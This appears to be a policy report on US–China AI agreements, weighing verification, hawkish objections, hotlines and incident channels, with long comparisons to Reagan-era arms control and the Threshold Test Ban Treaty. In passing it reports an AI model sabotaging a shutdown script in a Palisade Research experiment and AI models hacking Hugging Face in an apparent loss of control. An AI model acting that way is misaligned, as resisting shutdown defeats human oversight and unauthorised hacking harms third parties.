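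The other warning is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while the countries that complied refrained from building such weapons. R Street thinks this was worse than the naval case because nobody expected the violation.

R Street blames both failures on the difficulty of verification and the small penalty for defecting. It expects the same problems with AI because it sees no measure of AI comparable to naval tonnage. Counting a model's parameters, or weights, does not reliably show what the model can do.

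The convention supports R Street's claim about verification. But it never had a standing international verification system, so its failure also shows what can happen when states ban something and don't check. While R Street concludes that Washington should not sign, an advocate of verification could use the same failure to argue against signing without inspectors.

The naval treaty's failure is harder to blame on poor verification. Battleships are hard to hide, and Japan left openly, giving the two years' notice the treaty required. Even with perfect inspection, the other navies would only have learned what Japan had already announced. They needed to be able to catch up quickly, but battleships take years to build.

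How much this matters for AI depends on what the parties give up. If American companies kept their chips and data centres busy with permitted work, they could restart large training runs fairly soon after China left. If an agreement had closed the data centres or broken up the research teams, the US would be much closer to Britain's position in 1934. A country planning to leave could also stockpile chips and ideas beforehand. An agreement can reduce the danger by requiring long notice periods and letting each side keep the capacity to resume. Negotiators would have to secure those terms, because inspections can't provide them.

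R Street also objected to Washington putting its Treasury secretary in charge of the talks, arguing that a finance ministry should not set technical norms for AI. It feared that officials looking for something to announce at a summit would drift into binding commitments. So far they have not. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed in September to set up a safety channel and, according to the White House, to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Neither step limits what an American company may build.

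### Which objections verification could answer

These arguments, and others that hawks make, come down to five objections.

| Objection | What the hawk expects | Would verification answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | China signs and secretly carries on | Largely, if it reveals violations early enough |
| Loss of the American lead | Both sides comply and the US gives up its advantage | No |
| Leaked secrets | China learns American methods through inspections | No, and more inspection makes it worse |
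| Weak enforcement | The US finds a violation and does nothing | Partly |
| Disbelief in the shared risk | The US gives something up to prevent a danger that isn't real | No |

**Cheating.** The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes Bessent making the simplest version of this objection on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this objection could be removed by verification that showed whether the Chinese had paused.

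Sean Durns, a foreign affairs analyst, doubts that it would. In the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China*, he points out that China broke up important American intelligence networks in the country about 15 years ago and has often caught Washington by surprise since. This is a good reason not to rely on spies alone, but a weaker objection to an agreement that also gives inspectors access or requires data centres to keep tamper-evident records.

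Verification can also come too late. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines an agreement to declare large training runs in advance. He warns that a system that discovers a forbidden run only after the model is trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". He therefore proposes checks during training and a fast procedure for challenging anything suspicious.

Some hawks, including Dodge and Hochberg, would object even if China complied perfectly, because a slowdown helps the country that is behind. In May, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the US keep its lead, and said the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). People who worry about AI safety often want the US to keep its lead too. In July, Anthropic urged tighter export controls (Seth 2026, *US hardens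 AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Some supporters of a strict halt, however, openly accept that the US would lose its lead.

Inspections can't help here because verification, as Daley puts it, "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." He thinks a deal that only required each side to warn the other about large training runs would be easier to accept than a cap, because both could keep developing AI. But a government that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to give even a warning.

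The best replies cast doubt on how much the lead matters. Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague and host on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, argued that a lead of three to six months may matter less than how quickly each country adopts AI in its economy and military. McGuire agreed that speed of adoption matters, but said it could not make up for a gap of eighteen to twenty-four months. Mallaby also pointed out that the lead doesn't protect America from dangerous models that anyone can download. He wanted a deal covering both countries, because an American ban on releasing such models would achieve little if Chinese companies kept publishing theirs. McGuire replied that the best downloadable models are Chinese, so the first step is to hold China's AI back.

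A different reply accepts that the lead is valuable and proposes to bargain with it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will never agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the US to be ready to pressure China into a mutual deal with what they call "the threat of throttling". McGuire would also use pressure, but to build a lead that he seems reluctant to give up. Salib and Goldstein think the pressure is useful only if Washington is prepared to settle for terms China can accept.

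Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that talks with China would probably involve intellectual property theft. Inspections could make this worse, because an inspector who checks how a company trains a model may also learn how to train a better one. Dodge and Hochberg think that proprietary models make effective verification impossible. The usual reply is to design checks that reveal very little beyond whether a company complied. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) treats trade secrets as one of the main technical objections to a slowdown, but still considers one workable. Daley is less confident, and calls it conjecture that monitoring of AI computing could protect secrets from a determined state.

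The Versailles example is mainly about weak enforcement. Dodge and Hochberg write that the other powers knew Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the will to stop it. Durns argues that this might happen in Washington because officials who have staked their reputations on an agreement become invested in the process, and elected politicians who supported it are reluctant to admit that it failed.

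Verification helps a little, since clear evidence is harder for a government to ignore than an ambiguous satellite photograph. But Durns's officials could ignore clear evidence too. Daley would have the two sides agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on penalties that escalate from extra inspections to losing access to the other's market. This would make inaction more embarrassing, though nobody can force a future president to impose the penalty.

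**Disbelief in the shared risk.** Few prominent hawks say that AI is harmless. More often they accept a danger that calls for an agreement other than a slowdown. The shared danger McGuire describes is a terrorist with a powerful model, and the guardrails Bessent described in May were meant to keep such models away from "nonstate actors". The two governments could address that danger by guarding their models and controlling who uses them, without slowing AI development.

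Loss of control is the danger that would justify limiting AI development itself, and hawks disagree about what to do about it. Dodge and Hochberg take it seriously, citing a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still did so in seven. Dodge and Hochberg write that this makes it "incredibly important" to control the spread of the most advanced AI. But they also say that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one, and conclude that America should go as fast as possible.

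At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, but Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Inspections could not have narrowed that disagreement, because they show what China is building, not whether it's dangerous. A president who doubts the danger would need evidence about the AI itself, such as experiments like Palisade's or incidents in which companies lose control of their own systems.

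### A hawk who fears cheating and a hawk who wants the lead

A small example with invented numbers shows why the objection about the lead is so different from the objection about cheating. Suppose a hawk in Washington scores four possible outcomes by how good they are for the US:

| | China keeps the limit | China breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps the limit** | 3 | −5 |
| **US races** | 2 | 1 |

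This hawk thinks mutual restraint is the best outcome, because it avoids a shared danger. Her worst outcome is holding back while China cheats. Let c be her confidence that China will keep the limit, from 0 to 1. On average, her two choices are worth:

- Restraint: 3c − 5(1 − c) = 8c − 5
- Racing: 2c + 1(1 − c) = c + 1

Restraint is better on average when 8c − 5 is greater than c + 1, so her confidence, c, must be above 6/7, or about 86%. At 80% confidence she would race, because racing averages 1.8 and restraint 1.4. At 90% she would hold back, because restraint averages 2.2 and racing 1.9.

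Verification can make her more confident that China is complying, because China is less likely to cheat if it expects to get caught. It can also make cheating less harmful, because the US finds out sooner. If early detection changed the −5 to −1, she would need only 67% confidence. But a hawk who thinks a secret Chinese breakthrough would be catastrophic might replace the −5 with −50, and would then need about 98%.

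Another hawk agrees with all the scores except that he gives 4, not 2, to racing while China holds back, because he prefers a commanding American lead to mutual restraint. Racing is now worth 4c + 1(1 − c), or 3c + 1, and restraint is better only if c is greater than 6/5, which is impossible because confidence can't exceed 100%. Even if he were certain that China would comply, he would get 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. Faster detection doesn't change his mind either. If the US could spot cheating instantly and resume racing without any loss, the −5 would become 1, and racing would still be better for him at any level of confidence above zero.

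Verification can win over hawks whose main fear is that China will cheat, but not those who prefer an American lead to mutual restraint.

The example assumes that China's choice doesn't depend on America's. In a real agreement, China would probably stop complying once it saw the US racing, so the second hawk would get his 4 only until then and would afterward be back at 1. If he expected that to happen quickly, he might settle for a lasting 3. Verification could help persuade him by letting China catch the US racing, though advocates don't usually present it to hawks that way.

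McGuire's answer is that chip controls can hold China back whether or not it agrees. For a hawk like him, evidence about smuggling, cloud access and Chinese chip production therefore matters more than evidence about inspections. If the controls turned out not to work, the 4 would no longer be available and mutual restraint would look better.

It can be hard to tell which kind of hawk is speaking. When Bessent said in September that America can't pause because China won't, he sounded like the first. When he said in May that keeping the lead was of the utmost importance, he sounded more like the second. A negotiator would want to know whether he would accept a pause if he were certain China had stopped.

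## The case for starting with commitments that cannot yet be verified

In 2026 several American analysts argued that the United States and China should start with steps that need no inspection because they require very little of each country or closely match its own interests. For example, the two countries can set up a hotline without knowing which kind of hawk Bessent is. Limits on AI could come later, though the analysts disagree about whether to aim for them.

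### Talks with nothing to trade

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, made the most modest proposal. They want technical experts from both governments to meet often and compare how they test AI models and what they do about the dangers they find. The two countries would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the term "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment to describe this approach, in which each country takes safety measures at home for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned.

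In their Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) had already suggested that such talks cover a shared understanding of the risks and best practices for reducing them. Neither topic requires a promise. An expert who hears how the other country tests a model can judge the method and decide whether to use it at home.

MacCarthy and Schonander adopt both topics but narrow the risks to those engineers can treat as technical problems. They list cyberattacks, help making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output, such as defective code, that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure. They would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They would also avoid pressing China to stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, because Beijing would see that as an indirect way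 to hold back its companies.

A country can't really cheat on this arrangement, because it hasn't promised the other side anything. An American lab tests whether its model would help a terrorist build a weapon because the terrorist might attack Americans, and that reason holds whatever Chinese labs do. If Chinese officials gave a misleading account of their testing, the Americans would lose a few hours and perhaps come away with a false impression.

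McGuire, the hawk, wants more from the talks than MacCarthy and Schonander do. He hopes the talks will eventually produce agreements that constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this would turn an exchange of information into an arms control negotiation. They also think it is too early to adopt the industry analyst Paul Triolo's suggestion that the two governments define red lines for things like AI-enabled cyber operations. Red lines might come "eventually", they write, after regular contact has restored a minimum of trust. But they end by advising the two governments not to aim for a binding treaty "or even shared norms", and talks that don't aim for shared norms seem unlikely to produce red lines.

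### Small steps with pacing in view

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also asks for little at first, but with a larger purpose. It came out in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, and recommended that the two governments begin discussing how to slow the most advanced AI if they ever had to. It proposed five results for the September talks:

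1. an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
2. a definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI, serious enough to justify pacing
3. a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
4. a joint declaration that both countries should publish their latest research on alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend) and on keeping AI under control
5. a joint statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control of AI, with a commitment to discuss pacing.

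None of these commitments would stop a company from training a model. The centre argues that they require "mutual self-interest" rather than mutual trust, and that Beijing has such an interest. The Communist Party mainly wants to stay in power, the centre reasons, and an AI that caused chaos across China would threaten its rule. The centre thinks the party probably worries less about Chinese labs, which it believes it has under control, than about an American lab rushing to release a dangerous model under pressure from investors. If so, Chinese officials have a selfish reason to attend and listen.

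The red phone is the easiest item to defend on these grounds. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. If a similar swarm escaped from an American lab and attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing would see an attack coming from American servers and might take it for an act of the American government. Washington would want to call at once for its own sake, without an inspector to compel it, to explain what had happened and pass on whatever might help the bank defend itself.

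A government whose secret military model had escaped would have to reveal the model to warn anyone, so it might prefer to say nothing. The other side could not tell from that silence whether an incident had occurred.

Still, a hotline is much less risky than a limit. The hawk in the earlier example needed to be about 86% confident of Chinese compliance before she would accept mutual restraint. Suppose that on the same invented scale an honest Chinese warning is worth 2 to her, running the channel subtracts 0.1, and she neither gains nor loses anything else if China never calls. If c is again her confidence in China, the channel is worth having when 2c is greater than 0.1, so she needs only 5% confidence. She would need more if Washington started to treat silence as proof that all is well. If that mistake subtracted 1 whenever China hid an incident, the figure would be about 37%. So the US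 can safely set up a hotline with very little trust in China, provided that it keeps up its own monitoring.

The Center for American Progress argues that the proposal on research might benefit the US even if only the Americans published, because Chinese labs that used the research would be less likely to lose control of their models. The center would not share other American technology as freely, given China's record of taking foreign companies' intellectual property.

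It took its definition of a threat from Chinese state television. In a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the talks, the broadcaster asked for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition", and for Washington to prove that its rules applied to American companies. The centre replies that they mostly do. The US has held up releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, while exempting Chinese open models from its testing arrangements.

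But the administration has kept those arrangements secret, so China cannot read the rules that are meant to reassure it. Publishing them would be an easy way for Washington to make parallel action more convincing, because China could see what American companies are required to do, even if it couldn't check whether they comply. The centre already wants the rules published for domestic reasons.

### What the two governments have done

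The official talks began badly in Geneva in May 2024, when the United States sent experts but China sent diplomats. The White House's Tarun Chhabra and the State Department's Seth Center led the American team, according to Brookings, but the discussion drifted to politics and trade.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander suggest this statement might be a model for any understandings from the new dialogue. As they describe it, the two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, not whether to follow it. Each had its own reasons to keep AI away from that decision, and would presumably have done so even if the other had refused. The statement therefore did not need inspectors, but for the same reason it may not have changed what either military did.

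Interest in talks revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold a dialogue. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit. According to Roytburg, China's commerce ministry said afterwards that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these exchanges as part of consultations on trade. MacCarthy and Schonander had instead recommended keeping AI safety separate from disputes over chips.

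The visit produced the first written commitments of 2026, and each government issued its own text. ChinaTechNews quotes the American text in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese text is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of the eight.

The understanding on military decisions came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent described it on television the next day, and AsiaOne carried his remarks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is the Chinese account of the meeting.

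| | American account | Chinese account | What each side has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting next "by November 2026" | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting next "in November 2026" | Meet and exchange views |
| Incident channel (September) | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" | Set up the channel; neither text requires anyone to report anything |
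| Military decisions (November) | Humans should always be involved | No mention; Xi calls for AI to remain "under human control" | Unclear |

None of these statements includes a way to check compliance. The two texts on the September measures match closely except in what they call the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's text, published a day later, calls it AI throughout, as does its account of the Shenzhen meeting. So China does not seem to have kept the only promise that the public could check, at least in English. The difference is minor, but it shows that the two governments can describe the same agreement differently within a day.

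A more practical problem with the channel is that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough to use it for, or what each government would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). If a Chinese lab lost control of a model for an hour and then shut it down, China could stay silent without breaking the agreement. Even a perfect inspection would find no violation, because the agreement does not require China to report the incident.

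In New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides would use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Knight and Singer had proposed a similar agenda in April. Bessent also said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither his televised account of the summit nor Xinhua's report mentions a session taking place.

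The military understanding is vaguer still, and Bessent described it in several ways in one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The broadest of these rules would prevent a drone from choosing a target by itself, while the narrowest would allow it as long as a person had ordered the operation.

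Xinhua's report contains none of these versions. Xi spoke about human control of AI in general and did not mention armies. China may well accept the understanding as Bessent described it, but an American official who later accused Beijing of breaking it would have trouble showing what Beijing had agreed to.

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent saw no conflict between the restrictions and the understanding. He said in the same interview that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that keeping humans in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*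 that the meeting went ahead in a friendly mood, with some hand-holding and a brief hug, but that the dispute over chips remained unresolved.

This is mildly encouraging for supporters of parallel talks because it suggests that the two countries can discuss AI safety while fighting over chips. A Chinese official might conclude that no amount of cooperation on safety will get the chip controls relaxed. Both could be right, because Washington never offered to relax the controls in exchange for cooperation on safety.

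### If only one side keeps its word

Hawks object that an unverified promise constrains only the side that intends to keep it. Dodge and Hochberg made this argument about treaties, and the problem is worse when nobody checks compliance. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that some critics expect any cooperation with China to be impossible to monitor or enforce.

These steps bind the honest side to almost nothing. The US can attend meetings and answer a hotline without slowing down any of its labs, and it may still benefit if China is dishonest. Former American officials said the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chinese officials can use the meetings the same way, since explaining how a model is tested for dangerous abilities also gives some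 idea of what it can do. The US therefore has more to fear from revealing too much than from China breaking a promise.

The reply is less convincing for alignment research. The centre's claim that better alignment and control are not a long-term competitive advantage is doubtful, because a model that reliably does what its operators want is safer and also a better product and a better weapon. If American labs published everything they knew about making models obedient while Chinese labs published nothing, China could catch up a little faster. A hawk might accept that disadvantage to make a Chinese accident less likely.

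It doesn't fully cover the military understanding either. If both countries read "involved" loosely, neither loses anything by it. But suppose the American military read it strictly and required a person to approve every target, while China quietly let its drones fire on their own. The US could then lose a fight between drone swarms, where seconds count, because it had kept its word. The US can avoid this danger by insisting on the loose reading, but then the understanding restrains neither country.

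### A first step or a substitute

Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council in September how small commitments might grow into larger ones. Governments would start with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with an alert channel, which is similar to the last step, and have announced nothing about verification.

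Parallel steps work because each country would take them anyway, which limits how far they can go by themselves. A country that would slow down along with its rival may refuse to slow down alone. A pacing agreement would therefore make each country's restraint depend on the other's, which is the sort of bargain that MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep out of the talks. It would also give each country an incentive to cheat, and ten years of successful meetings about testing methods would not remove that incentive.

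Talks could also make a bargain easier to reach by giving doubtful leaders evidence of the danger. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, calls the Hugging Face attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control could look like. She thinks honestly showing China what American labs are seeing would be "a huge way" to influence it. The Center for American Progress wanted the US to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack and let the Chinese ask questions. If the talks left both governments more frightened, they would have a stronger reason to want limits and to pay for ways to check them.

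The record so far gives more support to people who fear a substitute. Of the five results the centre asked for, September produced a version of the red phone and a date for more talks, though not talks about pacing. The announced outcomes include no definition of a threat, no declaration on research and no joint statement about losing control. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Between the nuclear statement and Shenzhen two years later, the subject broadened from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general, but the new commitment is less precise than the old one.

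Calling this a failure after a few months would be unfair, and without the talks there would probably be no limits on AI either. The small steps would do harm only if they made larger ones less likely, for instance by giving both presidents an achievement to announce whenever someone asked about the dangers of AI. Bessent has already listed the Shenzhen understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If they agreed there on a short list of incidents each side must report, it would be a modest sign that the channel is turning into a commitment.

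## What verification did in Reagan's arms control

None of the 2026 commitments required inspectors. People who want the US and China to go further and accept real limits often cite Reagan's missile treaty, which put American inspectors inside a country he had called an "evil empire". But his administration also demanded inspections that it turned out not to want, and its demands for better verification in two other negotiations coincided with years of delay.

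### An offer that some supporters expected Moscow to refuse

In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach most of Western Europe. NATO responded in 1979 with a two-part plan. The US would prepare to station 572 new missiles in Europe while trying to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles.

Reagan announced his opening position, the "zero option", in November 1981. The US would cancel its new missiles, which it had not yet deployed, if the Soviets scrapped all of theirs. Most analysts thought Moscow would never agree, and historians still argue about whether Reagan's officials wanted it to.

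The motives were mixed, according to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), a history by former American officials. Some supporters thought that a simple, popular offer would win over the European public. Others seem to have backed it because they expected the Soviets to reject it. Reagan himself liked the idea of eliminating a whole class of nuclear weapons. The West German government also pushed for a zero option to weaken a mass peace movement, as *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* describes.

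At this stage the two sides were divided over the terms of a treaty, not over verification. The American draft of February 1982 called for strict verification but did not specify any measures. Moscow objected that it would have to destroy hundreds of existing missiles while the United States gave up only planned ones. It also wanted British and French nuclear weapons to count on the American side. In November 1983, as the first American Pershing II missiles reached West Germany, the Soviet delegation walked out.

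The talks resumed in March 1985, just as Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and over the next two years he gave up the Soviet conditions one by one. He stopped asking for compensation for the British and French weapons. At Reykjavik in 1986 he offered to remove all the missiles from Europe if each side could keep 100 warheads elsewhere. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that a missile treaty be part of a package that also restricted Reagan's missile defence programme. In July he agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide.

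The day before the Soviet leadership approved the February concession, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum arguing for it mainly on the basis of American politics. Yakovlev argued that the right wing dominated the administration and the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, so only a major Soviet initiative could produce a treaty before Reagan left office. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, has published the memorandum in a collection of documents on the treaty.

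American missiles mattered too. Bohlen and colleagues find it hard to believe that the talks would have ended as they did if the US had not deployed them. Hawks who want to pressure China before negotiating can fairly cite this. But the US then gave up the missiles that had created the pressure, and few hawks propose giving up chip controls.

### The American retreat on inspections

The US presented its detailed inspection demands on 12 March 1987. The most ambitious would have let inspectors visit suspicious sites at short notice, even if the other side had never declared them.

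Historians and officials disagree about how the Soviets reacted. The National Security Archive says Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting inspections at "any time and place", and that in April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more than the US was prepared for. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) says Soviet negotiators asked many questions, explained little of their own position and said publicly that they wanted tougher inspections than the Americans did.

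The Soviet draft treaty of 27 April fits both accounts. It left out inspections of suspect sites, the most intrusive American demand, but it would have let inspectors into private factories and American bases in third countries, which went beyond the American proposal. The agency was also writing for senators who were about to vote, so it had a reason to credit American persistence.

By August, the US had to think seriously about Soviet inspectors in American factories. Time magazine reported that some hard-liners had seen the demand for inspections at 24 hours' notice as a way to make Moscow reject a treaty. The FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies now resisted the demand because they feared Moscow would accept it. A Pentagon official said the idea of Soviet inspectors in an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall". American negotiators narrowed the demand to a few facilities.

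The administration's own explanation was that a total ban needs less checking. This was partly an excuse, but it was also true. If each side could keep 100 warheads, an inspector who found a missile would have to work out whether it was permitted, whereas under a total ban any missile found after the deadline would be a violation. American experts had made the same point to the Soviets in April, months before the retreat.

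The final treaty kept most of the March proposal:

| | American proposal, March 1987 | Treaty, December 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Each side lists its missiles, sites and equipment | The same |
| Destruction | Inspectors watch | The same |
| Declared sites | Short-notice visits | Up to 20 visits a year at first, falling to 10, until 2001 |
| Undeclared suspect sites | Short-notice visits | No right to visit |
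| Factories | Permanent monitoring of declared plants | Permanent monitoring of one plant in each country |
| Satellites | No interference or concealment | The same, and the Soviets open the roofs of some missile shelters on request |

An American inspection official, in a talk published by the National Academies, reminded his audience that the treaty was not "an anyplace, anytime" arrangement.

The factory monitoring was nearly dropped as well. Once both sides had agreed to stop producing the missiles, the US no longer thought monitoring was essential. Then, in October 1987, the Soviets disclosed that the first stage of the banned SS-20 looked almost the same as that of the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. A plant at Votkinsk assembled both missiles, and an inspector looking at a finished first stage could not easily tell whether the treaty banned it.

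The solution was to station American inspectors outside the Votkinsk plant for thirteen years to check anything leaving it that was large enough to be an SS-20. The Soviets wanted equal treatment and got a similar post at a rocket factory in Magna, Utah, although that factory posed no comparable problem.

By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice the 846 that the US destroyed.

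### What won over the Senate

The Senate approved the treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. Four conservative Republicans (Jesse Helms, Malcolm Wallop, Steve Symms and Gordon Humphrey) and one Democrat, Ernest Hollings, voted against it.

Some conservatives objected to the verification. James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Time that the weaker inspections would not guarantee that the Soviets wouldn't cheat. Other objections had nothing to do with cheating, so even perfect inspections would not have answered them. Helms complained that the treaty destroyed missiles but let the Soviets keep the nuclear material inside the warheads. This was true, because both sides removed the nuclear devices and guidance systems before destroying the rest. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, worried about the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces. He had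 raised this in Moscow in February 1987 as an objection to Reagan's more sweeping ideas about eliminating nuclear weapons.

Bohlen and colleagues consider the inspection rules essential to winning the Senate's support. There is good evidence that senators cared about the rules, since in May 1988 Senate leaders delayed the debate until Washington and Moscow settled several disputes about how the inspections would work. Without inspectors, the treaty would probably have lost many more than the five votes it did.

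Still, stricter inspections don't seem to have decided the margin. When the administration weakened its demands in August 1987, Senator Orrin Hatch, a conservative ally of Reagan's, predicted a "hue and cry for stronger verification measures". The administration did not restore the broadest inspections, yet Hatch was not among the five senators who voted no.

Gorbachev's concessions offered hawks a simpler reason to vote yes. The treaty gave the US what Reagan had asked for in 1981, and the Soviets destroyed far more missiles than the Americans did. A senator who assumed that Moscow would hide a few could still think the treaty was a good deal.

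Reagan's reputation probably helped too, since it was hard to accuse him of being soft on communism. Some people still did. Howard Phillips, who ran a group called the Conservative Caucus, called him a "useful idiot" for Soviet propaganda. We can't tell from one vote how much his reputation mattered compared with the terms or the inspections, though experiments on hawkish leaders can vary one of these at a time.

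The three causes also depended on one another. Gorbachev's willingness to admit inspectors was one of his concessions, and Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow at the time, thought it became a symbol of growing trust between the two countries. If so, agreeing to verify produced some of the trust that Reagan's proverb placed before verification.

### The test limit that waited sixteen years

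Advocates of AI agreements mention the Threshold Test Ban Treaty much less often. Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Ifft, one of the negotiators, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that they produced the whole treaty, including its verification rules, in five weeks. The Senate did not approve it until September 1990.

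The official reason for most of the delay was a dispute about measurement. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect an explosion that large, but they were less good at measuring it. Analysts recorded the strength of the seismic waves as a magnitude, M, and estimated the explosive power, q, from a formula:

M = A + B log q + a correction for the local rock

The values of A and B came mostly from American tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic wave. The rock under the Soviet sites absorbs less, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there. The US had seen this effect in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

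In 1977 an official American panel agreed that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested. If Soviet rock distorted the signal as much as Alaskan rock did, for example, a legal 150-kiloton test would still look like about 290 kilotons after half the distortion was removed on the formula's logarithmic scale.

According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), this is why the US kept accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations in the 1980s. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that supported a complete test ban, so he was not neutral. But Ifft agrees on the main technical point. British scientists corrected more fully for the rock, and experts eventually accepted their lower estimates as more accurate.

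The measurements also had random error. American officials called them accurate within a "factor of two", meaning that if the Soviets set off exactly 150 kilotons, the estimate would fall between 75 and 300 about 95% of the time. Pentagon officials therefore told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that this was very unlikely, because a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less only about one time in 40.

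They are right about the odds, but the Pentagon had a point too. To avoid accusing an honest country more than one time in 40, Washington would have to ignore any single reading below 300 kilotons. A real 300-kiloton test would then have an even chance of escaping an accusation.

This matters much less if the other side cheats repeatedly. Averaging four independent readings, on the same logarithmic scale, reduces the factor-of-two uncertainty to a factor of about 1.4. Readings from four legal tests at 150 kilotons would average less than about 212 kilotons 39 times out of 40, and readings from four illegal tests at 300 would average more than 212 just as often. The Nixon and Ford administrations had similarly reasoned that the US would notice a sustained programme of illegal tests, and that one or two undetected tests would give the Soviets little military advantage.

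Averaging could not fix a mistaken correction for the rock. To address this, the treaty called for each country to tell the other the true size of some of its past tests so that analysts could calibrate their formulas. But this exchange would happen only after ratification. Senators hesitated to approve the treaty because of uncertainty in the measurements that ratification would have helped reduce.

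Reagan's solution was CORRTEX, which measures an explosion from close up. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. The administration said this would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, although Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic stations could do about as well.

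The two countries tried out their methods at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists came to Nevada in August, and Americans went to Kazakhstan in September. In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American bomb at 155 to 163 kilotons, slightly over the limit. The distant Soviet seismic stations, which American officials had dismissed as unreliable, measured it at 140. American officials said the test was legal, and it may well have been, since the CORRTEX readings exceeded the limit by less than the margin of error. The US had made less allowance for error when it judged Soviet tests.

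### How much of the delay verification caused

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that the experiment's success led to ratification. But Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations used verification mostly as a pretext, because they did not want further limits on testing.

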